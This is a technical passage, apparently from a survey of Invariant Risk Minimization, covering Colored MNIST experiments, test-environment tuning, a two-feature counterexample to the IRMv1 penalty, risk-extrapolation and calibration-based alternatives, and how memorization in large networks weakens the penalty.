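Arjovsky and colleagues also checked invariance directly. The network outputs a single number, so they plotted how often the label was 1 at each output value, with one curve per environment. The curves coincide if the predictor is invariant. IRM's curves were closer together than ERM's but separated at extreme outputs, probably because few examples fall there.

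As Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge, methods that match feature distributions within each class could in principle solve the task as well as IRM, because the digits and the labels have the same distribution in every environment. The task therefore does not show that IRM is better than those methods.

### The network and the penalty schedule

The network is small, with two hidden layers of 390 units and about 306,000 parameters. Its input is a 14 by 14 pixel image with a red and a green channel. *DivIL* (2025), which reuses the 2019 settings, lists 501 training passes, a learning rate of about 0.0005 and batches of 25,000 images, the size of a whole environment.

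The penalty weight $\lambda$ stays at 1 for the first 190 steps, when training is close to ERM, and then jumps to about 91,000. Calculating from the task's probabilities, for a network that recognizes digits perfectly, IRMv1 ranks the shape-only predictor above the ERM predictor only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 62. The later value of $\lambda$ is more than a thousand times that threshold.

The penalty schedule seems to matter. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the method, reports trouble stabilizing training with a gradually increasing penalty. After seeing the original code, the programmer concluded that the important thing was to start with something close to ERM.

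### Tuning with the test environment in view

The 2019 settings came from a random search over 50 trials. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the network with the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. For ERM, they set the hyperparameters arbitrarily.

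This favors IRM because only the test environment shows that color is a bad cue. As in the linear tests, validation data that resemble the training data would favor a small $\lambda$, whereas selecting by the minimum over all three environments favors settings that suppress color. ERM had no comparable search, although training length or regularization strength might also affect how much it relies on color. This selection rule also can't be applied when the test environment is still unknown.

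To remove the advantage, Kamath and colleagues ran both methods 100 times with random settings from the 2019 search ranges, using squared loss. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, so tuning alone does not explain its better result on this task. But the network with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the training environments, computed with $\lambda$ fixed at a million for every network, had a notably worse test loss than always predicting zero, even though there were good networks among the 100.

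Later work continued to select on test-domain data. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) calls this "the standard for CMNIST", and it also chose the search ranges for all methods by looking at test performance. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contains the same description. The DomainBed benchmark, by contrast, tunes IRM and ERM the same way.

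### Changing one property at a time

Choe, Ham and Park (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the task to see when IRMv1 works. They used a network with 256 units per hidden layer and raised $\lambda$ from 1 to 10,000 after 100 steps. They averaged all results over ten runs.

They first varied the difference in color error rate between the two training environments, keeping the average at 0.2. When the rates are equal, color is as stable as shape in the training data, and no method can tell which of them will fail. IRMv1 beat ERM whenever the rates differed, and its test accuracy exceeded 50% once the difference reached 0.05. As the difference grew, IRMv1's accuracy approached the grayscale network's 70.6%.

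Next, they made shape less stable by giving the two environments different rates of label noise, averaging 25%. The color error rates stayed at 0.2 and 0.1. When the noise rates differed by 0.05, IRMv1 reached 70.4%, above the 66.2% it reached with equal noise. When they differed by 0.1, shape varied as much as color did, and accuracy was close to 50%. With larger differences, accuracy fell toward ERM's level. These results support Arjovsky and colleagues' claim that IRM tolerates small violations of invariance, but they also mean that IRMv1 relies on whichever cue is more stable in training, even if it is the wrong one.

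Adding environments did not improve IRMv1's accuracy. With color error rates spread between 0.1 and 0.3, it scored 70.1% with two environments, 69.6% with three, 68.3% with five and 68.4% with ten. The extra environments have error rates between the two extremes, so they add little evidence about the one spurious feature. Choe and colleagues suggest that the slight decline comes from smaller differences between neighboring environments.

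Other changes affected the comparison with ERM more. These are the test accuracies:

| Version of the task | ERM | IRMv1 | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 classes | 19.6% | 67.6% | 71.6% |
| 5 classes | 41.0% | 62.0% | 71.7% |
| 10 classes | 39.2% | 58.6% | 71.9% |
| 2 classes, color weaker than shape | 61.6% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| 2 classes, no label noise | 92.7% | 91.0% | 97.9% |

The first three versions give each class its own color. With ten classes, IRMv1's lead over ERM shrank from 48 points to 19. Its training accuracy was 83.4%, well above the 75% that shape alone allows, so the network was still using color, memorizing labels or both. Arjovsky and colleagues use one multiplier for all outputs, but Choe and colleagues gave each output its own. They suspect that the penalty becomes less effective when it sums squared derivatives over many outputs.

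In the fourth version, color agreed with the label only 55% and 65% of the time in the two training environments. ERM's accuracy no longer fell below chance, but relying on color still lowered it by ten points, and IRMv1 recovered all ten points.

The most worrying version for IRM is the one without label noise, where shape predicts the label perfectly, as it would in a carefully labeled dataset of clear pictures. Color still lowered ERM's accuracy by about five points, which left room for improvement, but IRMv1 did slightly worse than ERM even after 10,000 steps instead of 500. Choe and colleagues suggest that the differences in color were too small to exploit next to such a strong invariant signal. Another possible reason is that the penalty is almost zero for any network that fits almost every training example, whichever features it uses.

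They also built a text version from movie-review sentences. A period usually marks a positive sentence and an exclamation mark a negative one, with the same noise and error rates as in Colored MNIST. On a test set with the punctuation reversed, a small network on averaged word vectors scored 30.4% with ERM and 61.4% with IRMv1. An oracle trained on the original sentences with the same label noise scored 61.5%. The search over 50 settings again used the reversed test set.

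### What the design makes easy

Colored MNIST has one strong shortcut, and its designers knew what it was. They divided the images so that only the shortcut's reliability would vary. Someone with data from two hospitals has no such control. The shortcut may be unknown, it may be equally reliable in both hospitals, or the invariant features may vary as well. Choe and colleagues call the experiment "largely proof-of-concept" in their slides and add that ERM could work just as well if the training examples are diverse enough.

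*Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) argues that IRM also benefits from the similarity of the training environments. In Colored MNIST, an image reveals little about which environment it came from. If a network could tell the environments apart, it could encode that information in its features. Few feature values would then occur in both environments, so the invariance condition would have little to compare. The paper introduces a harder version, CMNIST+, in which the relation between color and label differs more between environments. As the training data moved toward this version, IRM's accuracy gradually fell. Choe and colleagues found that larger differences help, but in their experiment both colors stay about equally common in every environment, so color alone does not reveal the environment.

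*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used the original IRM code on another colored MNIST, with two colors for each label. One environment mixed the two colors 60:40 and the other 40:60. IRM did no better than ERM, while a grayscale network worked perfectly. If no color occurred with both labels, color would identify the label in every training environment and the IRM penalty would not discourage relying on it, which would explain the failure.

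A high score in a single test environment is also weak evidence of invariance. A rule that predicts 0 for red digits and 1 for green ones would score 90% in the Colored MNIST test using only color. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* warns that a poor choice of test environments can give a false sense of invariance, and recommends a varied set. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* uses three test environments, with color error rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9.

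*Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (Lin, 2022) reports that IRM methods perform significantly worse with a slightly larger model or less training data.

Researchers still use the same design. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a study of text classifiers, creates its training environments by varying the strength of known shortcuts.

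## Two binary features: where the linear penalty accepts a wrong predictor

The IRMv1 penalty checks only whether rescaling the predictions would lower the risk in each environment. On Colored MNIST, this was enough to reduce a network's reliance on color. Kamath and colleagues simplified that task to two binary features to solve it exactly. They found that with somewhat cleaner labels, the best predictor that passes the check relies on color even more than ERM's predictor does. Adding more environments of the same kind does not fix this.

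### One model, two settings

The label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The feature $X_1$ stands for the digit's shape and $X_2$ for its color. Each equals the label, except that $X_1$ has the wrong sign with probability $\alpha$ and $X_2$ with probability $\beta$. Only $\beta$ varies between environments, so shape is the invariant feature. The risk is half the mean squared error, so a predictor that always outputs zero has a risk of 0.5.

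Kamath and colleagues compare two versions of IRM. In the full version, the classifier can be any function of the features, while in the scalar version it can only multiply a single feature by a number. IRMv1 approximates the scalar version and approaches it as $\lambda$ grows. Linear classifiers on several features accept exactly the same predictors as the scalar version, so the difference between the two versions comes from restricting the classifier to be linear.

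The first setting copies Colored MNIST, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta$ equal to 0.1 and 0.2. Both versions of IRM find the invariant predictor, $0.5X_1$. ERM's predictor always has the same sign as the color. In a reversed environment with $\beta = 0.9$, ERM's risk is 0.985, while the invariant predictor's risk stays at 0.375.

In the second setting, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 and 0.25, so shape is the more reliable cue in both training environments. The two versions of IRM now disagree:

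| Predictor | Output when shape and color are both 1 | Output when shape is 1 and color is −1 | Risk at $\beta = 0.2$ | Risk at $\beta = 0.25$ | Risk at $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9375 | 0.4464 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each predictor's output changes sign when both inputs do. If each predictor is written as $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, the weight on color is 0.25 for ERM and 0.33 for scalar IRM.

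The first three predictors always have the same sign as the shape, so they all misclassify 10% of examples in every environment, but their confidence is wrong in the reversed environment. When shape and color agree, scalar IRM's output of 0.9557 corresponds to a probability of 97.8%, yet the two features match the label only half the time. When they disagree, shape matches the label in 98.8% of cases, but scalar IRM gives it a probability of only 65%.

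### How the errors cancel

With squared loss, rescaling a predictor $\varphi$ cannot help if $\mathbb{E}[\varphi^2] = \mathbb{E}[Y\varphi]$. Scalar IRM's predictor can be checked by hand. When $\beta = 0.2$, both features match the label in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%. Only the shape is right in 18%, and only the color in 8%. This gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi^2] = 0.74 \times 0.9557^2 + 0.26 \times 0.2943^2 \approx 0.698$$

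$$\mathbb{E}[Y\varphi] = (0.72 - 0.02) \times 0.9557 + (0.18 - 0.08) \times 0.2943 \approx 0.698$$

When $\beta = 0.25$, both sides are about 0.665. The predictor therefore has zero penalty in both environments. But the average label at a given output is not the same in both, as invariance requires:

| Output | Average label at $\beta = 0.2$ | Average label at $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9557 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
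| 0.2943 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The larger output is too high and the smaller one too low. Scaling both down would reduce the first error and increase the second, and the two effects cancel exactly in each environment. An unrestricted classifier could lower one output and raise the other, so the full version of IRM rejects this predictor.

Léon Bottou, one of the authors of the 2019 paper, worked out when such predictors exist, and Kamath and colleagues include his derivation. Let $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b = 1 - 2\beta$. For the predictor $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, the scalar condition is

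$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2ab\,w_1w_2 = a w_1 + b w_2$$

Subtracting the equations for two environments with different $b$ leaves $2a w_1w_2 = w_2$. One possibility is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the invariant predictor or zero. The other is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

The square root is real and non-zero only if $a^2 > 1/2$, so $\alpha$ must be below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. Colored MNIST has $\alpha = 0.25$, which rules out these extra solutions. With logistic loss, the extra solutions appear when $\alpha$ is below about 0.077.

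The extra solutions do not depend on $b$, so they satisfy the scalar condition for every $\beta$, including the reversed environment. More generally, the derivative in the penalty is linear in $\beta$ for any predictor, so if it is zero at two values of $\beta$, it is zero at all of them. Adding more environments of this kind therefore imposes no constraints beyond those from the first two. Theorem 9 gives a stronger guarantee for linear regression, but it does not apply here because flipping a sign at random does not add independent noise.

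Adding environments can still change which predictor scalar IRM selects, through the risk term. The wrong predictor's risk is about $0.25 - 0.165b$, which is below the invariant predictor's 0.18 when the average $\beta$ is less than about 0.29. If the average exceeds about 0.71, scalar IRM selects the solution with a negative weight on color. Between these values, it selects the invariant predictor.

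For other noise levels, the formulas imply that the wrong predictor has the lower training risk when the average $b$ exceeds $a\sqrt{2a^2 - 1}$. With 5% label noise, this happens when color is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time on average. With no label noise, the condition cannot hold, because shape alone has zero risk. This failure therefore needs some label noise, but not too much, so it does not explain why IRMv1 failed to beat ERM on the noise-free version of Colored MNIST.

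Increasing $\lambda$ makes the predictor worse in the second setting. IRMv1 starts at ERM's predictor when $\lambda = 0$ and moves gradually toward scalar IRM's, putting more weight on color. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) notes that many later methods build on the same penalty. The gap therefore matters beyond the 2019 method.

### The same setting with networks

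Kamath and colleagues also repeated their 100-run comparison of networks on Colored MNIST using the second setting's probabilities. This time, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. For each method, the network with the best training objective did about as badly at test time as always predicting zero.

The exact solution predicts that IRMv1 should do worse than ERM, but IRMv1 did not do worse in the trained networks. The networks had to estimate the penalty from samples, could not recognize every digit and may not have reached the best solution. A second architecture, which processed the grayscale image and the color in separate branches, was closer to the two-bit model. It made IRMv1's disadvantage easier to see, especially when color was the stable feature and shape the unstable one. The disadvantage was generally less visible with logistic loss.

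*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in the same setting, ERM averaged 73.3% accuracy over ten runs and IRMv1 averaged 76.8%. A perfect shape rule would reach 90%, as would the exact predictors of both methods, so the shortfalls come from imperfect digit recognition and training as well as from the objective. The experiments confirm that IRMv1 loses most of its advantage here, but they do not confirm that it does more harm than ERM in ordinary networks.

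### Problems that the full version shares

The full condition would rule out the wrong predictor that the scalar condition accepts in the two-bit model. But even with the full condition, IRM can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct an example with two features that each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the average label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$. The relation between the label and the pair of features varies across environments, so an invariant predictor can use either feature but not both.

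$X_1$ takes each value a third of the time. $X_2$ is zero with probability $1/3 + 2\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the environment and lies between −1/6 and 1/3. The risks are

$$R(0.3X_1) = 0.47, \qquad R(0.3X_2) = 0.47 + 0.09\,\theta$$

If $\theta$ is negative in all training environments, IRM chooses $0.3X_2$. As $\theta$ approaches 1/3, the relation between $X_2$ and the label stays the same, but $X_2$ is almost always zero and becomes uninformative, so the predictor's risk rises to 0.5, the same as for the zero predictor. Its risk is never more than 0.03 above that of $0.3X_1$, but the example shows that a predictor can be invariant and have the lowest training risk without having the lowest OOD risk.

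Requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in every environment would select $X_1$. Kamath and colleagues consider this requirement too strict in general because, like distribution matching, it fails when the label proportions change.

Invariance in training must also carry over to new environments. It can fail to do so even if a number $\theta$ describes each environment and the probabilities of all inputs and labels change continuously with $\theta$. In one example, $\alpha$ stays at 0.1 while $\beta$ rises to 0.3, and from then on $\beta$ stays fixed while $\alpha$ changes. Even infinitely many environments from the first stretch would not reveal that shape becomes unreliable in the second.

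The guarantee becomes possible if the probabilities are analytic functions of $\theta$, meaning that a power series describes them around every point. The values of such a function on a small interval determine it everywhere on a connected range. For full IRM with finitely many possible inputs and labels, whatever is invariant across almost any two environments is therefore invariant across the whole family. For the scalar version, the proof needs a continuous range of training environments. Even then, it guarantees only that a predictor satisfying the scalar condition in those environments satisfies it across the family, and the wrong predictor in the two-bit model satisfies that condition everywhere.

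Sampling noise causes a different problem. Kamath and colleagues take three environments with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta$ equal to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, for which both versions find the invariant predictor. They then shift the probabilities slightly, as a finite sample would:

| Environment | Exact $\alpha$ | Shifted $\alpha$ | Exact $\beta$ | Shifted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
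| Second | 0.25 | 0.255 | 0.2 | 0.195 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.251 | 0.3 | 0.302 |

Scalar IRM now returns the zero predictor, because after the shift only zero satisfies all three equations for the two weights. IRMv1 allows small violations, so at low $\lambda$ it gives nearly the same predictor on both sets of environments. As $\lambda$ increases, its solution for the shifted set jumps to zero. Kamath and colleagues suggest that $\lambda$ should grow with the sample size at a suitable rate, which they do not specify. They also propose allowing the classifier to be slightly worse than optimal in each environment, but leave open how to implement this for the full version.

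### Requiring equal risks

The wrong predictor has risks of about 0.151 and 0.167 in the two training environments, while the invariant predictor has a risk of 0.18 in both. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, treat differences in risk between environments as a warning sign. Their method, REx, extends robust optimization, which covers only mixtures of the training environments, by also allowing negative weights in the mixture, as long as the weights add up to 1.

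In the two-bit model, this reaches the reversed environment. A $\beta$ of 0.9 equals 14 times 0.25 minus 13 times 0.2, and the same combination of the two training distributions gives the reversed one exactly. The wrong predictor's risk there is therefore

$$14 \times 0.1673 - 13 \times 0.1508 \approx 0.38$$

Extrapolation turns a difference of less than 0.02 between the training risks into an increase of more than 0.2. If the training risks are equal, extrapolation leaves them unchanged. In other problems, negative weights can produce negative probabilities, so the combination need not correspond to a real environment.

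The simpler and more stable variant, V-REx, penalizes the variance of the risks:

$$\min_f \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}} R^e(f) + \lambda \operatorname{Var}\left(\{R^e(f)\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\text{tr}}}\right)$$

In the two-bit model, the risk of $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ changes with $b$ at the rate $w_2(aw_1 - 1)$. The risks are therefore equal only if $w_2 = 0$ or $w_1 = 1/a$. In the second setting, the lowest risk is 0.18 when $w_2 = 0$ and 0.28 when $w_1 = 1/a$, so V-REx selects the invariant predictor if the penalty is strong enough.

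Chen and colleagues prove that adding the V-REx penalty to IRMv1 leaves exactly the predictors that full IRM accepts in this model. With networks in the second setting, V-REx alone reached 82.9% accuracy, six points more than IRMv1. A fixed-weight combination of the two penalties reached 81.6%, so this experiment gives little reason to keep the IRMv1 term. Chen and colleagues keep it because V-REx weakens faster when the training environments are similar. The V-REx penalty is a variance, which depends on the square of the difference in risks, so its gradient becomes very small.

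An invariant predictor can have different risks in different environments, however. In Example 1, its risks are 10 and 20 because the label is noisier in one environment, so V-REx penalizes it far more than the pooled predictor. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx cannot distinguish a poor fit from unavoidable noise, and they report that IRM succeeds and REx does poorly when the label noise varies between environments. They prove that equal risks identify the causal weights in a linear model if the environments include three different interventions on each input, but only when the label noise stays the same. A predictor can also have equal risks without being invariant, as in the Gaussian model, where one that used only environmental features had equal error rates in training.

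On the other hand, REx selects the better predictor in the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, because the risk of $0.3X_1$ is the same in every environment. It can also help when the environments contain different kinds of inputs. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or color shades also differed between environments, and V-REx beat IRM on all three. They also tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. At some of the strongest imbalances, IRM never did better than chance, while V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials on the three versions, so V-REx also depended heavily on its settings. On four standard datasets from DomainBed, its average accuracy was within one point of ERM's.

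### Requiring calibration in every environment

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) addresses the cancellation of errors. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that 90% of the patients it gives a 90% probability of illness are ill. If the true share is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be calibrated on the pooled data, but it probably relies on something that differs between the hospitals.

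A classifier that is calibrated in every environment is also invariant, because the average label at each output is the same in all of them. Conversely, a single adjustment to an invariant classifier's outputs calibrates it in every environment without increasing its squared error in any of them. In the two-bit model, only the invariant predictor and the zero predictor are calibrated in both environments, and the risk term favors the invariant predictor. IRMv1's penalty depends only on a weighted average of the calibration errors, so errors at different outputs can cancel.

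The training penalty that Wald and colleagues propose, CLOvE, compares pairs of examples. For $m$ examples from one environment, let $p_i$ be the classifier's confidence in its prediction for example $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for that environment is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i - p_i)(c_j - p_j)\,k(p_i, p_j)$$

where the kernel $k$ measures how similar two confidence levels are. Overconfidence at one level therefore cannot simply cancel underconfidence at another. One kind of cancellation remains possible, because $p_i$ does not record which label the classifier predicted. If 90% predictions are too confident for one label and equally underconfident for the other, the errors can still offset each other. The symmetry of the two-bit model rules this out for the predictors in the table.

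Wald and colleagues also prove results for linear models with Gaussian features. In their classification model, if the environments are in general position and there are more than twice as many of them as spurious features, a classifier that is calibrated in every environment ignores all the spurious features. The theorem assumes unlimited data, and they regard their theory as motivation for using calibration in deep networks rather than a full justification. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and Liu, 2024) extends the link between calibration and invariance to overlapping groups, which can depend on both the inputs and the label.

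Calibration can also help with model selection, since measuring it requires only data from the training environments. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks with each of ERM, IRM and CLOvE on Colored MNIST. The average ECE on held-out data from the training environments correlated with test accuracy at −0.92, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

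The two-bit model gives the same ranking. These values of the ECE follow from the probabilities in the second setting and do not come from the papers:

| Predictor | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.25$ | $\beta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IRM | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ERM | 1.1% | 1.1% | 30.1% |
| Scalar IRM | 1.5% | 4.0% | 36.5% |

The predictors rank in the same order by average risk over the two training environments as by risk in the reversed environment. But the differences in average training risk are small, so a modest sample could hide them.

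*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) points out that an invariant model need not be calibrated, since it could be overconfident by the same amount in every environment. The paper therefore measures how much the expected calibration error (ECE) varies between environments.

ERM's row in the table shows a weakness of this measure. ERM's ECE is identical in both training environments, although its errors have opposite signs. With two training environments of equal size, this is true of any predictor that is calibrated on the pooled data. Yoshida and Naganuma exclude such cases by assuming that networks are overconfident at every level. They also include the test environment in their comparison, and ERM's ECE in the two-bit model rises to 30.1% there.

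On Colored MNIST, they found that IRMv1 was more consistently calibrated than ERM, and that a larger $\lambda$ improved its calibration in the test environment. The pattern was different on three other datasets, consisting of rotated digits and two collections of pictures from different sources or in different styles. They stopped training early to make the methods' test accuracies similar. These are the averages over the three datasets:

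| Method | Test accuracy | Variance of the ECE |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4% | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1% | 31.1 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8% | 9.4 |

IRMv1's calibration varied more than ERM's on all three datasets, although one image dataset accounts for most of the difference in the averages. IB-IRM, which adds the information bottleneck to IRMv1's penalty, had more consistent calibration than ERM on two of the three.

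## Large networks that memorize their training data

A large network trained on a limited number of images can fit every training example, including those with wrong labels. The IRMv1 penalty is then close to zero in every environment, whatever features the network uses. This problem does not arise in a two-bit model, which is too small to memorize anything, or in the theorems for linear models, which assume unlimited data. In experiments, IRMv1 lost much of its advantage over ERM as networks grew or training data shrank. Two modified methods, Bayesian IRM and Sparse IRM, recovered much of that advantage on artificial tasks. Memorization does not explain all of IRM's failures, however.

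### Why the penalty vanishes

Take a binary classifier with logistic loss. The margin $m$ of a training example is the network's output times the label, which is 1 or −1. A positive margin means a correct prediction, and a larger one means more confidence. If a number $w$ multiplies the output, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-wm})$, and its derivative at $w = 1$ is

$$-\frac{m}{1 + e^m}$$

| Margin | Probability given to the label | Derivative | Squared | Squared, times 10,000 |
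|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | −0.269 | 0.072 | 723 |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.033 | 0.0011 | 11 |
| 10 | 99.995% | −0.00045 | 0.0000002 | 0.002 |

IRMv1 averages these derivatives over an environment and squares the average. In a network that has not memorized its data, the wrong predictions have positive derivatives, and the penalty is small only if they balance the negative ones. In a network that fits every training example, all the derivatives are negative, but they are close to zero when the margins are large. If every margin is at least 10, the penalty adds at most about 0.002 per environment to the objective, even with $\lambda = 10{,}000$.

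At a margin of 5, the same $\lambda$ still adds a substantial 11. But the network can lower both the risk and the penalty by scaling up its outputs. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) show formally in *Malign Overfitting* that the IRMv1 penalty favors large margins when a classifier can separate the training data.

Colored MNIST shows how little a larger $\lambda$ helps. A predictor that uses only shape and outputs the right probabilities has zero penalty but a risk of 0.56 per environment, because a quarter of the labels are flipped. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$, a network that has memorized all the labels has a lower objective than this predictor once its margins exceed about 6.8. The 2019 value of about 91,000 raises this threshold only to 8.1. Both thresholds were calculated for this report.

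Lin and colleagues prove a general version. No classifier can improve on a training loss of zero, so a network with zero loss satisfies the IRM constraint in every environment, whatever its features. It also has the lowest possible risk, so it solves both IRM and IRMv1. Squared loss can reach zero, though logistic loss only approaches it. Unlike the nonlinear counterexample of Rosenfeld and colleagues, this argument does not depend on a specially constructed representation. Networks that rely on shape and networks that rely on color can both reach zero loss, and the IRM objective does not favor either, so the argument does not show that training must find a bad solution.

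The earlier theorems avoid this problem because they use the true risk, which averages over all the examples an environment could produce. Suppose a network has margins of 10 on its training images and is just as confident on new images from the same environment, but wrong on 20% of them. Each wrong prediction contributes about 10 to the derivative, so the average is about 2 and the true penalty is about 4, compared with 0.0000002 when measured on the training images.

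### Larger networks and smaller datasets

Lin and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST with ERM and measured the IRM penalty without applying it. The networks had between 64 and 1,024 units per hidden layer, and the training sets had 10,000 or 20,000 images. The penalty rose as the networks learned to use color, then fell to almost zero as they memorized the data. At that point, changing the color could still affect the prediction on 60% to 70% of test images. The penalty approached zero sooner in larger networks and with smaller training sets.

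Applying the penalty helped only partly. Under IRMv1, REx and the related method InvRat, the penalty again fell to almost zero, but 20% to 40% of predictions still depended on color.

They also varied the amount of data for a network with 390 units per hidden layer. These are the test accuracies:

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
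| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

IRMv1's lead over ERM shrank from 57 points to 5. The grayscale network lost only 8 points, so the difficulty of learning digits from fewer images explains little of the decline.

Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, varied the width of the network instead. With 20,000 training images, the test accuracies were:

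| Units per hidden layer | ERM | IRMv1 | Sparse IRM | Grayscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 23.5% | 55.6% | 64.7% | 66.9% |
| 160 | 25.6% | 62.4% | 65.9% | 67.3% |
| 390 | 25.4% | 47.3% | 67.9% | 70.0% |
| 640 | 24.8% | 36.8% | 68.5% | 71.6% |

IRMv1 did best with 160 units and lost 26 points as the network grew wider, while the grayscale network kept improving. With 50,000 images, which are harder to memorize, IRMv1 lost only eight points over the same increase in width.

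Varying the network's width tests the memorization explanation better than varying the amount of data, because less data can hurt IRM even without memorization. Lin and colleagues showed this with a four-input linear regression, which cannot memorize hundreds of noisy labels. When they reduced the data from 5,000 examples to 500, IRMv1's test error rose from 2.2 to 13.8, while ERM's stayed between 27 and 31. The likely cause is sampling noise in the penalty, which may also contribute to the decline on images.

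Weight decay, an ordinary form of regularization that penalizes large weights, stopped IRMv1 from memorizing labels but did not by itself produce a good invariant predictor. With 10,000 images and no weight decay, IRMv1 reached 95.2% accuracy in training, about ten points more than is possible without memorizing labels, and 21.8% in the test. A weight decay of 0.01 lowered training accuracy to 65.3% and raised test accuracy to 49.8%, still 17 points below Bayesian IRM. With a weight decay of 0.1, the network was close to chance even in training.

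### A posterior over classifiers

Bayesian IRM, the method of Lin and colleagues, replaces the single classifier in IRM with a posterior distribution, which weights possible classifiers by how well they explain the data and by a prior. Given the current features, it estimates one posterior $q_e$ for each environment and one posterior $q$ for the pooled data. The penalty for an environment with data $D^e$ is

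$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim q_e}\left[\log p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\left[\log p(D^e \mid w, \Phi)\right]$$

The penalty measures how much better an environment's own classifiers fit its data than the shared ones do. If the features include color, the best weight on color differs between environments, so their posteriors differ and the penalty is positive. Lin and colleagues argue that a single best classifier is unstable when data are scarce, and that averaging over many plausible ones reduces overfitting.

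Exact posteriors would take a lot of computation, so the method uses Gaussian approximations, and only for the classifier. It estimates each environment's posterior by taking one gradient step from the shared one. It also uses the same random draws for both terms, so that much of the sampling noise cancels. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 on the small network and 1.1 times as long on ResNet-18, a standard image network with more than ten million parameters.

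Bayesian IRM's gains were largest where IRMv1 had overfitted most. With 10,000 images, widening the network from 64 to 1,024 units reduced REx's accuracy from 55.2% to 32.4%, but Bayesian IRM's only from 67.4% to 63.5%. With 50,000 images and 390 units, Bayesian IRM was less than one point ahead of REx.

The theory does not guarantee this success. Lin and colleagues prove that the penalty tends to zero for features without spurious information as the data grow, but they do not prove the converse, that a small penalty implies such features. If $\Phi$ memorized the training labels and passed them on, the same classifiers would work in every environment and the posteriors would agree. Bayesian IRM could therefore fail in the same way as IRMv1. It did not fail this way in the experiment with 10,000 images, where accuracy was 66.7% in training and 66.4% in the test.

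### A limit on features or weights

Zhou and colleagues start from a linear model whose inputs include invariant features, spurious features and pure noise. If there are more features than training examples, a model that uses all the features can fit the labels perfectly, so its IRM objective is zero. If the spurious and noise features alone outnumber the examples, the model can do this without the invariant features. This holds regardless of how the environments are structured, whereas in Theorem 9 sufficiently diverse environments rule out every wrong predictor.

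Sparse IRM limits how many features the model may use. When the limit equals the number of invariant features, a set of wrong features that small usually cannot fit all the labels, so its objective value is higher than that of the invariant features. Zhou and colleagues state that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features.

Du and Banerjee (2025), in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, found errors in the proof that come from confusing sample averages with averages over the whole distribution. Their corrected theorem keeps the logarithm and adds a polynomial dependence on the number of invariant features. It still assumes an exhaustive search, which covers about 17 trillion subsets when 10 of 100 features are invariant.

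For neural networks, Zhou and colleagues limit the number of weights instead. During training with the IRM penalty, their method learns a probability of keeping each weight and caps the sum of these probabilities. The published algorithm keeps half the weights. In the network with 390 units per layer, that leaves about 150,000 weights, three times the largest number of training images, so the limit does not rule out memorization, and the linear theorem does not directly explain the method's success. Du and Banerjee add that pruning weights is not the same as selecting features, since the last layer can still use every feature.

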